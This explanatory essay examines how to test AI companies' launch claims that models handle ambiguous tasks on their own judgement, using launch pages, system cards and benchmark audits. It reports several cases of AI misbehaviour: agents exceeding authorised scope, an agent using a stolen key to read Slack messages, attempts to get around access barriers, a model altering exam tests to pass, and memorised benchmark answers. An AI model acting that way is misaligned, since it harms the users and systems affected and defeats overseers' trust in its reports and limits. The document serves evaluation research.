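# Checking AI companies' launch claims that a model handles ambiguous tasks on its own judgement

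## What companies claim about judgement when they launch a model

A judgement claim is an AI company's statement that its new model deals well with unclear instructions or competing goals without guidance. Companies make these claims when they launch a model, usually near a table of test scores for programming, computer use and similar work. For example, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, it wrote that the model "handles ambiguity and reasons about tradeoffs without hand-holding".

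The sentence about ambiguity is harder to check than a test score because it gives no number and names no test that a reader could look up.

### The wording of the claims

The sentence appears under "First impressions" in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, and Anthropic attributes it to staff who tried the model before release. They also said that Opus 4.5 works out the fix when pointed at a complex bug running across several systems, and that tasks nearly impossible for an earlier model, Sonnet 4.5, were now within reach. Overall, they said, the model just "gets it". Anthropic doesn't say how many people tested the model or how many tasks they tried.

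SiliconANGLE (2025), a technology news site, reported the same day that, according to Anthropic, the model "requires less human guidance and handles ambiguity better". This version leaves out the testers and weakens the claim from no guidance to less guidance. When Anthropic launched the next model in the line, Opus 4.6, it used the phrase "without hand-holding" again, but this time credited it to outside companies with early access.

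OpenAI made a more detailed claim when it launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model is better than its predecessors "at making the right call" when instructions leave room for interpretation. OpenAI says it fills routine gaps from context and asks focused questions "when the answer could change the outcome". In Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the model can ask the user a question and keep working on whatever doesn't depend on the answer. If the user doesn't reply, it proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate, but waits for an answer before making consequential decisions.

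Anthropic made its next claim with Claude Fable 5.2, which launched on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). On the product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic writes that the model "takes on ambiguous problems for days" and checks its own work as it goes. It also credits the model with "strong architectural judgment" on large, loosely defined coding problems that span several repositories. Anthropic reports from its own testing that Fable 5.2 can keep ambiguous engineering work going for days while directing hundreds of subagents, helper agents that it gives parts of the job.

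An agent is a model that acts in several steps through tools such as a terminal, a browser or a code editor. To fix a bug, for example, it opens and edits files, runs the tests and reads the results. All three claims are largely about agents, because an agent that misreads an instruction may act on the mistake many times before anyone looks, whereas a chatbot's misreading of a question affects only one reply.

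### How the claims differ

Suppose a manager tells an agent, "Clean up the customer list before we move it to the new system." The task is underspecified, meaning its instructions leave out, blur or contradict something the agent needs in order to do it as intended. The phone numbers are in four formats. Some people appear twice with different addresses. Several hundred customers have bought nothing since 2019, and the manager hasn't said whether cleaning up includes deleting them.

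An agent cleaning up a company's customer records might standardise the phone numbers, merge the duplicates, delete the old customers and then report back. It would have worked without hand-holding, but it may have destroyed records the company needs. Under OpenAI's description, the agent should choose the phone number format itself, ask before deleting any customers, and keep working on the phone numbers while it waits for an answer. On a strict reading of the Opus 4.5 claim, asking before deleting counts against the agent because a person had to step in.

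"Hand-holding" could also mean only needless help, so that one well-placed question would not count as a failure. Anthropic's announcement gives some support for this more generous reading. Anthropic praises the model there for needing no hand-holding, but also advertises a planning mode in Claude Code, its coding agent, in which Claude "asks clarifying questions upfront" and writes a plan that the user can edit before work starts. The praise and the feature are reasonably compatible, but a tester has to decide which reading to test.

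Fable 5.2's claim also covers how long the model can work, and a wrong guess does more damage in a longer job. An agent might have to merge the billing systems of three firms unattended over a long weekend. It could work for three days and test all its code, yet have been wrong since the first hour about which firm's prices apply. That agent would meet the claim about days of work but fail OpenAI's claim about consequential decisions. An agent that asked excellent questions but stopped every forty minutes to check whether to continue would satisfy most of OpenAI's description and still be no use for the weekend job.

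OpenAI's version also has its own difficulty. To ask only when the answer could change the outcome, the model must first judge which gaps are routine and which are consequential. If it mistakes deleting old customers for a routine step, it won't ask about it.

"Ambiguity" covers two different things in these launches. In the first kind, the goal is clear but the way to reach it isn't. The bug that runs across several systems is an example. SiliconANGLE explains the claim this way: a developer could ask Opus 4.5 to troubleshoot a bug without mentioning that the fix means reviewing more than one system. A capable agent can find that out by reading the code. In the second kind, the agent doesn't know what the person wants. The manager's wishes about old customers, for example, may not be written down anywhere the agent could read them. OpenAI's wording, about instructions that leave room for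 interpretation, clearly concerns the second kind. Anthropic's "loosely defined" problems could be either. A model that finds the cause of very hard bugs has shown skill at the first kind but may be quite ordinary at the second.

Companies give trade-offs less attention. The term appears only in the Opus 4.5 sentence, and the testers' remarks that follow include no example. The closest other reference is "architectural judgment" on the Fable 5.2 page, since choosing the structure of a large program usually means giving up some of one quality, such as speed, for more of another, such as ease of repair.

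### What a launch consists of

Companies publish claims about a model's judgement in a set of documents that don't all carry the same weight. The announcement is a web post that describes the model, its price and who can use it. A product page often accompanies it and may word things differently or include things the announcement leaves out. In the opening of the Fable 5.2 announcement, for example, Anthropic reports that testers found the model communicates more clearly than earlier ones.

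Launch announcements also include a table of scores, mostly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. Both OpenAI and Anthropic report scores on OSWorld, which tests agents on tasks on a desktop computer. The table for Fable 5.2 covers fourteen benchmarks and compares the model with two other Claude models, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI's table for Astra is longer and covers areas from computer use to abstract reasoning.

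The footnotes under a table give the conditions of the test, and some of them bear directly on judgement. OpenAI discloses that for FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, it gave Astra an extra standing instruction to avoid unrelated cleanup, follow the conventions of the codebase and create new test files only where necessary. The instruction therefore guided Astra on matters that a developer would hope a model with good judgement could work out alone, such as how much to tidy and which conventions to respect. Including it was not underhand, since OpenAI says that the text resembles part of what Codex normally sends and that nobody tuned it for the benchmark.

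That instruction was part of the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, instructions and memory and runs its steps. Codex and Claude Code each have one. The same model can behave differently in another harness, and OpenAI warns that its scores come from a research environment or its programming interface, where output may differ slightly from ChatGPT's.

Footnotes also state the effort level, the setting that controls how much computation a model spends on a task. Fable 5.2 has five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Anthropic reports each model's scores at the highest effort available unless it notes otherwise, and OpenAI reports Astra's best score at any level. Customers often run the models at lower levels. *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a developer guide in Anthropic's Claude Platform Docs, recommends starting at high and using max only to measure the best the model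 can do or for rare tasks where time and cost don't matter.

The same guide includes a warning that is in tension with the product page. According to Claude Platform Docs, Fable 5.2 sometimes ends its turn before finishing a long task. It lists what remains, offers to continue, or stops at an ordinary obstacle such as a timeout. This happens more often at low and medium effort. To address the early stops, Anthropic provides a passage that developers can add to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. The guide also covers agents that ask for approvals they don't need.

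None of this refutes the claim about days of work, which may well hold at high effort with the right instructions in place. But "without hand-holding" is ambiguous, because developers can put help in the harness, where the user never sees it, instead of in the conversation. An agent that runs all night without asking a question may be able to do so partly because of instructions a developer wrote beforehand.

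Companies refer readers to the system card, a long technical report published with the model, for the full test methods. Anthropic does so beneath the Fable 5.2 table. The card for Fable 5.2 also covers Claude Mythos 5.2. Gangwar (2026) explains in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that the two share one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while Mythos lacks those safeguards and is open only to authorised organisations. Several of the cybersecurity and biology scores in the Fable 5.2 table are Mythos scores.

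The last kind of claim is the customer quotation. OpenAI prints each customer's name and employer. For example, Niko Grupen, who heads applied research at the legal AI company Harvey, praises Astra for the way it "surfaces unsupported assumptions" in legal work. The Opus 4.5 page has about twenty quotations, most of them on coding, speed or cost. The one closest to the judgement claim comes from the makers of the note-taking application Notion, who found the model good at interpreting what users actually want. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) went through the testimonials for the November launch and noted that the first wave praised the model's grasp of what a user intends. He also thought the statements were AI-written, though more substantial than they used to be. Quotations like these come from customers the vendor picked and describe work that nobody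 else can inspect.

### Why the scores leave the claim open

Most of the scores in the table come from tasks with complete instructions, so they give little support to the claims about judgement in the text around it. Fable 5.2 may handle ambiguity better than its predecessor, but beating it on all fourteen benchmarks doesn't establish that. Benchmark builders have to mark every model by the same rule, so they decide in advance what a finished task looks like and tell the agent what it needs to know. ExploitBench, in the Astra table, tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. This is extremely hard, but the task is clear. The agent has no reason to ask questions, so the score can't show whether it would ask when it should.

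Some rows come closer to measuring judgement. Mowshowitz points out that on a few of the knowledge-work tests a judge evaluates the finished deliverable, so the result isn't fully objective. The judge's mark can reward sensible decisions, but it also rewards clear prose and good formatting, and a reader of the table can't separate them. OpenAI's table also has alignment rows, including a test of whether Astra tries to get around a refusal by an automatic reviewer. Those rows concern limits that somebody has already set, and a model could respect all of them and still guess badly about everything the user left open. No row gives the number of questions Astra asked or the share of them that mattered. OpenAI offers worked examples on the page for that part of the claim.

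A benchmark can count judgement as a mistake. In τ²-bench, a customer-service test, the model plays an airline agent and was expected to refuse a change to a basic economy ticket. Opus 4.5 found that the airline's rules allowed upgrading the ticket and then changing the flight, and the benchmark marked this as a failure. Anthropic presents this as creative problem-solving, but concedes that in other contexts cleverly working around an intended constraint could count as cheating.

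## Stating the claim so that a test could refute it

A supporter could reconcile Anthropic's claim about Opus 4.5 with almost any test result. If the model asks a question, they can call that good judgement, and if it guesses, they can call that working without hand-holding. To prevent this, a tester has to write down before the first run what the model should do and which result would refute the claim.

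### Six behaviours to test separately

The claim covers at least six behaviours, and a model may be good at some and poor at others. In the table, "gap" means one missing, ambiguous or contradictory item in the instructions.

| Behaviour | What to observe | What to compare it with | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing a gap | Whether the agent mentions the gap in a question, plan or report, or goes looking for the answer | The tester's list of planted gaps | The agent passes over gaps that a competent colleague would spot |
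| Settling it from files or context | Whether the agent opens the file that holds the answer and uses it | The same task without that file | It asks or guesses although the answer was within reach |
| Asking when it can't settle the gap | The number, content and timing of its questions | The same task with the gap filled in | It guesses on a costly gap, or asks just as often when nothing is missing |
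| Choosing a sensible default and saying so | The choice, and whether the final report states it | What several people in the user's position would choose | Most of them would reject the default, or the agent hides it |
| Keeping within limits | Every action in the log | The permissions the agent had | It crosses a limit, even if it finishes the job |
| Weighing competing goals | What the agent gives up, and for what | The same task with the priorities reversed | It makes the same choice whatever the priorities |

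Every row also needs a full-information control, which is the same task with every gap filled in. If an agent makes the same mistakes in the manager's customer list whether or not the manager has specified the phone format, the rule for duplicates and what to do with old customers, then it can't do the work at all, and its failure is no evidence about how it handles ambiguity.

Noticing is the hardest of the six to observe, because an agent can spot a gap without mentioning it. The model's written reasoning might reveal that it did, but OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It is safer to credit only what the agent tells the user or visibly looks up.

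To test whether an agent tries to resolve an ambiguity itself before asking, the tester can run the customer task twice, once with a policy in the shared folder that the company keeps all customer records for ten years, and once without it. A good agent finds the policy in the first run and asks about deletion in the second. If it asks both times, it probably didn't check the folder.

A sensible default should be easy to undo as well as likely to be right. If an agent archives the old customers' records instead of deleting them, the manager can restore them in a minute, provided the final report mentions the archive.

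The tester has to word limits the same way in every run. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's finding that plainer policy wording ended the airline workaround.

To test whether a model weighs competing goals, the manager's instructions might come in two versions. In the first, the manager says that the new system opens at noon and speed comes first. In the second, the manager says that auditors will check every record. A model that weighs goals should set doubtful duplicates aside in the first version and work through them in the second. If it does the same thing in both, it isn't weighing the goals.

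### When an agent should ask

A question takes up the user's time, and so does a wrong guess. Let p be the chance that the agent's default is wrong, L the loss if it is wrong, and c the loss from an interruption that settles the matter. The expected loss is p × L from going ahead and c from asking, so the agent should ask when p × L exceeds c.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the manager wants to keep the old customers. Restoring them after a deletion would take 120 minutes, and asking first would take 10. Then p × L is 0.3 × 120 = 36 minutes, which is more than the 10 minutes for asking, so the agent should ask. The chance of picking the wrong phone format might also be 30%, but converting the numbers again would take only 15 minutes. In that case p × L is 4.5 minutes, so the agent should pick a format, carry on and state the assumption in its report.

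An agent should ask when its chance of error is greater than c divided by L, which is about 8% for the deletion and 67% for the phone format. An agent that is 90% sure the manager wants the old customers deleted should therefore still ask, because its 10% chance of error is above the 8% threshold.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule. The agent works out V, the expected value of the best action given its current beliefs. For each question it might ask, it imagines the possible answers, updates its beliefs after each one, picks the best action again and averages the results to get V_post. The question is worth V_post − V, and the agent should ask it if that exceeds the burden of asking. In the deletion example, V is −36 minutes and V_post is 0 because the answer removes the risk, so the question is worth 36 minutes. If there were only an even chance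 that the manager knew the answer, the question would be worth 18 minutes, which is still enough to justify asking.

Other systems ask a question whenever the model's confidence drops below a fixed threshold, regardless of the stakes. Dong and colleagues compared their method with this approach on a mixture of two games. The model had to identify one of 100 animals for a reward of 1, or diagnose one of 15 diseases for a reward of 10. When each question carried a penalty of 0.01, their method scored 14.14 and the best-tuned threshold scored 11.49. A tester can adapt this design by building pairs of tasks with the same uncertainty but different stakes.

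The harm an error does depends on whether anyone will catch it. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) let a program standing in for the user correct the assistant after it had committed to an answer. Their method, which estimates the value of both asking and acting, then asked less and relied on corrections, while the other methods they tried asked more. Easy corrections are common in a chat, where the user reads every reply, but rare in the weekend billing job, where nobody looks until Monday and L keeps growing.

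Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly an answer becomes less useful as an agent works. They removed one piece of information from a task and gave it back at a fixed point in the work. On a set of tool-use tasks where the goal was missing, the agent solved 40% in at least one of three attempts if it never received the goal, 78% if it received it a tenth of the way in, and 50% at three tenths. By seven tenths, the information no longer helped. When the missing piece was input data, such as which source to use, early information raised the share from 33% to 46%, and information given halfway through raised it to 36%. The groups were small, some with as few as five combinations of task and model, so the figures are rough. Still, a tester should record when a question came as well as whether it came, because a question about the goal near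 the end of a job is almost no help.

How much an interruption burdens the user also varies, and the agent can't know this unless someone tells it. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of underspecified tasks, therefore describes the user to the agent. One version describes a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only if going ahead would lead to a factual failure. When the described user's time was less valuable, the agent got further with the work but gained less from each question.

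The rule applies to the agent's decision, however it turns out. When p is 0.3, an agent that deletes the old customers without asking still gets an acceptable result seven times in ten. A tester who scores only the final result would call that good judgement in most runs, so the score should also record whether the agent asked.

### Why needing no help isn't a virtue in itself

By this rule, an agent that never asks is sometimes guessing when it should ask. OpenAI (2025) took a similar view in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It told the assistant to work out "which actions are sensitive to assumptions" about what the user wants, and to ask as appropriate.

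Interruptions also take time, so an agent can ask too often. Suppose a job contains two gaps like the deletion and twenty like the phone format. An agent that never asks loses 162 minutes on average, 72 from the deletions and 90 from the phone formats. An agent that asks about every gap loses 220 minutes, and one that asks about the two deletions and guesses the rest loses 110.

With ten gaps of each kind, the order of the first two agents changes. Never asking now takes up 405 minutes, always asking 200, and following the rule 145. Whoever builds a test can therefore favor agents that ask less or agents that ask more by choosing the mix of gaps, so a report of the result should state that mix.

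Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found something similar on household tasks in which a simulated user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples from other users, their method satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, about six percentage points more than an agent that always asked, and it asked far fewer questions.

A harder objection is that sometimes nobody is there to answer. If the agent has to wait until Monday, c is two days. Instead of guessing or stopping, the agent can leave the deletion undone and finish everything else, as OpenAI describes Astra doing in Codex. This lowers c because the agent loses little time while it waits. A test should therefore let an agent postpone a step without counting that as a failure to finish.

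### Writing the claim down

OpenAI's statement that Astra asks when the answer could change the outcome could be restated as a prediction about 40 pairs of tasks. Every task leaves out some information, and the two tasks in a pair differ only in how much harm a wrong guess would do. The prediction is that Astra, running in Codex at high effort, asks about the missing information in at least 80% of runs on the more harmful versions and at most 20% of runs on the less harmful ones. If the missing information concerns the goal, Astra asks within the first tenth of the work. The tester may choose other numbers but has to choose them before seeing any results.

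This version of the claim can fail in ways that the original can't. If Astra asks in 85% of runs on both versions of a task, it catches most of the serious gaps, but the claim is false because Astra isn't telling the two versions apart. OpenAI also says that Astra is better at this than previous models, so the tester has to run GPT-5.6 Sol on the same pairs.

To estimate p, the tester can show the task to ten people who do this kind of work and count how many would have wanted something other than the obvious default. The tester can estimate L by timing the repair and c by timing the conversation. These estimates will be crude, and the tester should drop tasks where p × L is close to c, since reasonable people would disagree about what the agent should have done.

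The effort level belongs in the statement because it can change how often a model asks for clarification. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, asked for very little clarification when its effort level was set above low.

If "without hand-holding" is read strictly, Opus 4.5 should do as well on tasks with missing information as on the full-information control, without asking any questions. This test is fair only if the missing information can be found in the files, because a model can only guess at what the manager wants if it isn't recorded there. If the phrase is read more generously, to allow well-placed questions, the paired test for Astra also works for Opus 4.5.

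### Anthropic's evidence for Opus 4.5

Anthropic backs its claim with its own testers' impressions, customer quotations and an engineering exam. None of these tests the six behaviours, but some are stronger evidence than others.

The testers knew Sonnet 4.5 and could notice changes in everyday work that benchmarks miss, so their reports are a good source of things to test. But they worked for the company selling the model, and Anthropic doesn't indicate that anyone hid which model they were using. Anthropic calls their feedback remarkably consistent, but colleagues who talk to each other about a new model tend to agree. To make these impressions checkable, Anthropic could give testers a fixed set of tasks with planted gaps, hide which of two models did each one, and publish how often they preferred Opus 4.5.

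The customers have the advantage of working on real products and outside the company, but Anthropic doesn't say how many had early access, so readers can't tell what the twenty or so quotations are a sample of. Twenty satisfied customers would be impressive out of 25 but not out of 400. The percentages in the quotations also lack a base number. One customer reports 50% to 75% fewer errors in tool calls and in building code, without saying how many errors there were before. Notion, which praised the model's grasp of what users want, also said that it produces shareable content on the first try. Notion could make that claim testable by publishing the share of first drafts that users kept unchanged, for Opus 4.5 and for the model it replaced.

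The exam is the most substantial of the three. Anthropic gives it to applicants for performance engineering jobs, and reports that Opus 4.5 did better within the two-hour limit than any human candidate. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Tristan Hume describes how he built the exam. Candidates rewrite a slow program to run faster on a simulated accelerator, a chip that does many calculations at once. Their score is the number of clock cycles the program takes, so lower is better. More than 1,000 people have taken some version of the exam.

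According to a footnote in Anthropic's announcement, the record came from a method that combined several parallel attempts and selected from among them. Anthropic doesn't say there how many attempts it used. Using more attempts can greatly increase the chance of a record. If a single attempt has a 20% chance of beating the best human, the best of ten independent attempts has an 89% chance. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 is here* mentioned the use of multiple attempts in the same sentence as the result, where readers were more likely to see it.

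Selection works well on this exam because a computer can count the cycles and keep the fastest program. It wouldn't help with the customer list, because an agent could produce ten cleaned-up versions, some with the old customers and some without, and there would be no score for picking the one the manager wanted.

In the same footnote, Anthropic adds that the model matched the best-ever human candidate when it ran in Claude Code without a time limit. Hume lists 1,790 cycles for Opus 4.5 in a casual Claude Code session and says this roughly matches the best human result in two hours. With parallel attempts, the model reached 1,579 cycles in two hours and 1,487 in eleven and a half. But Hume also writes that the fastest human solution ever submitted, with unlimited time, is substantially better than anything Claude has achieved, so the footnote's "best-ever human candidate" is probably the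 best under the two-hour limit. That person had also made heavy use of Claude 4, an earlier model, so the comparison is with a human who had AI help.

Hume also watched a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 work on the exam in Claude Code. It passed the hiring threshold in under an hour and then stopped. Like most humans, it had concluded that the speed of memory made further progress impossible. After Hume told it what cycle count was achievable, it found the trick and matched the best two-hour human score. The result is impressive, but the model had misjudged when to give up, and a person who knew better corrected it. Hume doesn't say whether the runs with parallel attempts included the same hint.

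Anthropic says the exam assesses "technical ability and judgment under time pressure". Candidates do have to make trade-offs about which improvements to try first, but the goal is explicit and the score is a single number, so they don't have to work out what the examiner wants. A model could therefore set the record on the exam and still misjudge an ambiguous task, for example by deleting the manager's customers.

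Anyone can repeat the exam, which is an advantage over the other evidence. Anthropic has published the original with cycle counts for comparison. Anyone who repeats it should report a single attempt without hints as well as the best of several, and should protect the scoring code. Anthropic warns in the exam's notes that every solution below 1,300 cycles it received on the first day was invalid, because a language model had changed the tests to make the problem easier. Newer models may also have seen solutions during training, which makes their low counts harder to interpret.

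### OpenAI's evidence for Astra

OpenAI illustrates its claim with example dialogues about everyday tasks in which missing information could change the answer. The dialogues show that Astra can ask a useful question, and they help a tester understand what OpenAI means by a focused question. Because OpenAI picked them, they don't show how often Astra asks useful questions. If OpenAI published the exact requests, the standing instructions and the effort level, anyone could turn the dialogues into a small test by running each opening request twenty times on Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol and counting the useful questions.

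OpenAI reports numbers for its internal tests. At the top of its announcement is a test of scope, in which GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. The test grew out of a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model has to break into a vulnerable program and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI chose the hardest of these problems and placed a second copy of the flag in nearby infrastructure that the model had no permission to attack but could break into with less effort. A model fails if it goes after the second copy. Astra never went after the second copy, and it solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3% of attempts.

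This is good evidence that Astra avoids cheating even when it has a strong incentive to cheat and nothing prevents it. It is much weaker evidence about how Astra handles unclear instructions, because the task is clear and only the limit is unstated. OpenAI says it didn't build training exercises to match the test, though its training does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in general. OpenAI also warns that a result of zero on two planted services doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary, and the UK AI Security Institute saw Astra attack out-of-scope targets in simulated exercises.

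Knowing the number of attempts would make the zero easier to judge, because a model that never fails in 300 attempts could still have a true failure rate of about 1%. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol also needs a label giving the test version and effort level. It is 48% in the announcement, 55.4% at maximum effort in the main text of the system card, and 59.6% in a slightly updated version of the test. Astra's lead is very large on any of these, but a tester who got 57% for GPT-5.6 Sol wouldn't know whether that confirmed the launch figure.

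TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) also overstated the result, reporting that Astra exceeded its scope "in 0% of tests". The zero comes from one test, and OpenAI reports higher rates on others. In a test based on ordinary office work, for example, the model runs into a barrier such as an access-denied error and should respect it. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built this test after it finished training Astra, so training can't have targeted it. The stakes were mostly low, but an office agent is likely to meet barriers of this kind.

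Another of OpenAI's tests comes closer to the judgement claim, because its instructions are deliberately ambiguous. The model works in email, sales and project management software with similar-looking items and complicated permissions, and there is always a safe way to finish. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak, in 18.8% of runs, and Astra did in 3.4%. When OpenAI added its confirmation policy, which lists when an agent must stop for approval, the rates fell to 8.0% and 3.0%. The policy lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's rate far more than Astra's, which supports the idea that Astra has better judgement of its own about when to be careful.

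But these rates measure only harm. An agent that asked for approval before every click would score very well on them, but the manager would soon stop using it because of the interruptions. OpenAI could show whether Astra has this problem by reporting, for the same runs, how many tasks it finished and how many questions it asked.

OpenAI also tested Astra on real requests. It took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce that turn with simulated tools. Another model then flagged behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, which it found in 34 of Astra's turns (0.063% of tasks) and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's (0.135%). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) summarises this as roughly half as many flags, which is true but doesn't show how rare they were. Milder flags were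 far more common, at 13.6% for Astra and 19.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Because the requests are real, they contain the gaps that people leave in their instructions. OpenAI says that misbehaviour in coding work usually comes from the model being eager to finish and treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without permission. This evidence is weaker because the users all worked at OpenAI, a model did the marking, and Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being in a test in 9.6% of cases, against 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's advantage remained when OpenAI left out the cases where either model showed such awareness. Outsiders can't rerun private conversations, but OpenAI could let an independent group mark a random sample of the turns,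 including ones its own monitor passed.

The least favourable result is in an appendix on dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, which run on Astra. OpenAI gave a dot a series of tasks in which the limits often changed without the user saying so, and the dot had to infer them from business records, earlier decisions and common sense. OpenAI found no severe violations. Moderate ones, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, occurred in 8.6% of samples with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% with ten. Companies advertise their models' judgement for this kind of long, loosely supervised work. If OpenAI published a few complete episodes, outsiders could check whether a careful person would have inferred the same limits from the same records.

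## What the programming, agent and computer-use scores measure

The percentages in a launch table don't all count the same thing, as four rows of the table Anthropic published with Fable 5.2 in November 2026 show.

| Test | Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | What the percentage is |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (programming) | 49.1% | 42.8% | Average mark, with zero for any solution that breaks an essential requirement |
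| FrontierSWE v2 (very long programming jobs) | 69.9% | 65.5% | Average mark from 0 to 100% per job |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 51.4% | 41.4% | Not explained beside the score |
| OSWorld 2.1, offline set (computer use) | 89.3% | 79.5% | Average of partial credit |

Fable 5.2 scores far higher on OSWorld, which tests computer use, than on FrontierCode, which tests programming, partly because the two are marked differently. An agent that gets nearly everything right earns nearly full marks on OSWorld but may earn zero on FrontierCode.

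### SWE-bench and its hidden tests

For about two years, the best-known programming score was SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how it works. Each task starts from an issue (a bug report or request) that developers have already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, then edits the code. A program then runs two sets of tests that the agent hasn't seen. The first set failed on the old code and checks whether the agent resolved the issue, while the second passed on the old code and checks whether the agent broke anything else. The agent must pass every test for the task to count as solved.

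Real issues are often vague, so the original SWE-bench of 2023 contained a good deal of unintended ambiguity. The Verified version contains much less. According to *RealSWE* (2026), 93 Python developers reviewed 1,699 tasks and removed those with a poorly specified issue or unsuitable tests, which left 500. This was sensible if the aim was to measure programming skill, but it left only tasks whose issues the reviewers thought contained enough information.

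The agent still has to work out where the bug is and how to fix it, but its score depends only on whether the tests pass. It could rewrite half the project to fix one line and still pass, and it gets no credit for explaining what it assumed.

*SLR-Eval* (2026) reports that scores on the Verified version rose from 4.4% to 79.2% by December 2025 and 97% by September 2026. OpenAI had stopped reporting them by February 2026.

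One problem was faulty tests. OpenAI took 138 problems that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of these problems. Some tests were too narrow. In a task from the code checker Pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so an agent that wrote a good function under another name failed. Other tests were too broad. A task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests also cover two others that the same fix had dealt with.

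The other reason was contamination, meaning that a model has seen the test material during training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, including Opus 4.5, over as many as 15 turns to see what they remembered. When asked about a task from the astronomy library Astropy, Opus 4.5 named the right file and method and recited the four lines that the original developers had changed, along with the comment above them. That doesn't prove Opus 4.5 used its memory when it took the test, but nobody can tell from the score whether it did.

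The two faults make each other worse, because a model that has memorised the original fix has also memorised the names that a narrow test requires. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorised the parameter from a later version of the software.

OpenAI's audit found about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that scores 97% fails only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the faulty ones. Unless someone had repaired them by September, the model probably passed a large share of them from memory.

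This is a particular problem for anyone interested in judgement. Choosing a clear function name when an issue doesn't give one is a routine decision that an agent ought to make alone, but an agent that does so fails the Pylint task.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, which has 731 public tasks from larger projects and in more languages. OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of these tasks were broken too, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit on the forum LessWrong, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. It criticized the benchmark for testing a model's ability to "read maintainers' minds (or to have memorized them)".

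According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the model-ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of every past change. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* uses its own version of the test to prevent this copying. It hides the history from the agent, gives the agent a fresh repository with a single commit, and blocks the addresses of GitHub, where the projects are published.

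The repair is necessary, but it also removes history that an agent could legitimately use. A developer who finds an issue unclear often reads the history to see why the code looks as it does. It is good behaviour for an agent to fill a gap in the same way, but here the history also contained the answer. A better repair for a judgement test would keep the history up to the day of the issue and delete everything after it.

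Neither the Astra table nor the Fable 5.2 table has a SWE-bench row. The programming scores come instead from several newer tests, which differ greatly in how much of the task they leave unspecified.

### Terminal-Bench: hard tasks with full instructions

Terminal-Bench gives an agent a command line and a written task, and a program checks the result. One task is to build a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The instructions list the functions to leave out and explain how to treat odd cases. They even describe the hidden checks, which require the new version to give the same answers as the old one and run at least 5,000 times faster on average.

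Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) quotes this task as an example of a benchmark that specifies everything. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, was promoting a rival benchmark, and one task may not be typical. Finding a method that is 5,000 times faster without being told how takes great ingenuity, but the instructions specify exactly what the user wants. Because the target is stated, the agent also doesn't have to decide when to stop. Opus 4.5 got that decision wrong on Anthropic's engineering exam until Hume told it what was achievable.

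The version number matters a lot here. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives scores for the same models on two versions:

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 92.8% | 27.3% |
| Fable 5.1 | 91.4% | 55.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.9% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8% | 37.3% |

The four models score within four points of each other on the older version, with SWE-2 first, but SWE-2 scores less than half as much as Astra on the newer one. A company that advertised only the older score at launch would hide nearly all of the difference.

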